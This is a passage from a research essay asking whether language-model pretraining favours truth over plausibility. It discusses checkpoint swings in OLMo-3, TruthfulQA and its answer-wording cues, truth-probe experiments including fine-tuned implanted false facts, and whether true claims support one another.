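Wen and colleagues found similar swings in several other tests. In one, the answers to a series of arithmetic problems happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the last problem broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

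Random noise in training probably doesn't explain the swings, because a single further training step hardly changed the answers, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of computing an answer compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses.

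However, the examples in the truth test fit two tasks equally well, labelling what is true and labelling what sounds true. The swings therefore show that models can do both, and that the choice between them is unstable. They do not show that information about truth disappears from the hidden states when the answers are wrong.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found that probes of the same model family improved over pretraining, but it reports errors at only a few widely spaced points, so it could easily have missed swings between neighbouring checkpoints. Running a truth probe on the surprising claims at each of Wen and colleagues' checkpoints would show whether the truth direction changes along with the models' answers. If the direction remained stable, the instability would lie in how models use information about truth. If it changed, the pretraining objective would seem to favour truth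 over plausibility only weakly.

### Popular misconceptions

Testing models on claims that many people get wrong should show whether training favours what is true or what is often said. The best-known collection, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), has 817 questions in 38 categories. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, as we would expect if they had learned common errors more thoroughly.

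Those results describe models from 2021. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach human performance on a two-choice version from 2025. This is weak evidence that pretraining itself favours truth, because post-training can teach a model to reject well-known misconceptions.

The wording of the answers also often shows which ones are right. Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and number of negations, without showing it the questions. It separated right answers from wrong ones with 68.9% accuracy, mostly by using negation. The researchers released a reduced set of 476 questions on which the same features are almost useless (an AUC of 0.528). This set would be a better test for truth probes.

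Probes of once-popular beliefs provide some evidence against the simplest frequency view. Sturgeon and colleagues used a scale on which false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Before any character training, outdated claims such as those about the luminiferous aether scored about 0.38 in Llama 3.3 70B. Subject matter or wording, rather than past popularity, may explain most of the difference from simple falsehoods, because after character training, false claims on similar topics that the historical characters would have rejected scored close to the claims they would have accepted.

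Even so, we cannot use these claims to tell whether a direction tracks truth or present-day consensus. Most modern text that mentions the aether probably explains that it doesn't exist, so a direction that tracks consensus would also score the claim that the aether exists as false.

Changing the training text directly is more informative. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) used fine-tuning to implant false facts in models, then applied truth probes. On multiple-choice questions, the probes often scored the implanted facts as true, as expected if the direction follows the text a model has learned from. However, the probes also gave the false answers high scores in the original model, before fine-tuning, so some of this effect probably comes from their poor transfer to the multiple-choice format.

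### Do true claims support one another?

Defenders of a link between pretraining and truth can reply that a claim's frequency doesn't show how well it fits with other claims. A text that calls frogs reptiles conflicts with texts about tadpoles, amphibian skin and the classification of newts, even if few of them mention the misconception. A model may predict all these texts better if it uses a single account in which frogs are amphibians. If truths generally fit together across topics and most falsehoods do not, a model could detect even a common falsehood from its conflicts with other claims.

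The one-layer model cannot test this, because its facts are unrelated. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real text has many logical connections that their data lack. For example, if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C, and a person cannot be both alive and dead. Without such connections, only frequency can distinguish the correct attribute from incorrect ones.

Krestnikov's most relevant evidence comes from adding checks to the problems with consistent false rules, so that solutions in one area of mathematics had to agree with results in another. With the checks, models with 3.5 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2% without them. The figure also rose in larger models, from 49.6% to 64.2% at 12 million parameters and from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million.

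This is what the reply predicts, since a false rule becomes harder to maintain when it has to agree with correct results elsewhere. But Krestnikov used only pairwise comparisons here, which exaggerated the preference in his other experiments. He did not compute the share against all possible errors, and the effect may be much smaller on that measure. The shrinking gain in larger models is also hard to interpret, because pairwise comparisons exaggerate the preference more in small models.

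Experiments with implanted facts provide similar evidence. Sturgeon and colleagues report that, in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, many false facts behaved much like genuine knowledge after fine-tuning, but those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle. This may be because a falsehood about basic physics conflicts with far more of what a model has learned than an isolated falsehood does. Frequency could also explain the difference, because the model has seen basic facts far more often than obscure ones.

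*Truth-value judgment in language models* reports that truth probes are sensitive to sentences that support or contradict a claim. We would also expect this if the direction reflected how claims fit together, but the experiments cannot show whether such connections shaped the direction during pretraining.

Falsehoods can also support one another, as in the interconnected conspiracy texts that Miani and colleagues studied. The altered Wikipedia paragraphs are an extreme case. Their replacements are the same everywhere, which preserves nearly all the connections between names, so mutual support does little to make the model favour the real version. Real misconceptions rarely extend to every related fact, since most people who are wrong about frogs still hold correct beliefs about tadpoles.

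Mutual support would favour the largest set of claims that fit together, whether or not they are true. If a model were trained only on medieval astronomy, many of its training texts would agree that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. The reply therefore depends on the training text containing enough observations, measurements and records that conflict with popular errors.

Researchers could separate these possibilities using OLMo-3's public training data. They could look for misconceptions that appear there more often than their corrections, and sort them by how many other well-documented facts each contradicts. A misattributed quotation contradicts few other facts, while a mistake about which animals are amphibians contradicts many. If the truth direction follows frequency, a probe fitted on uncontroversial statements should score both kinds of misconception as true. If it reflects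 how well claims fit together, the probe should score the misattribution as true and the amphibian mistake as false.
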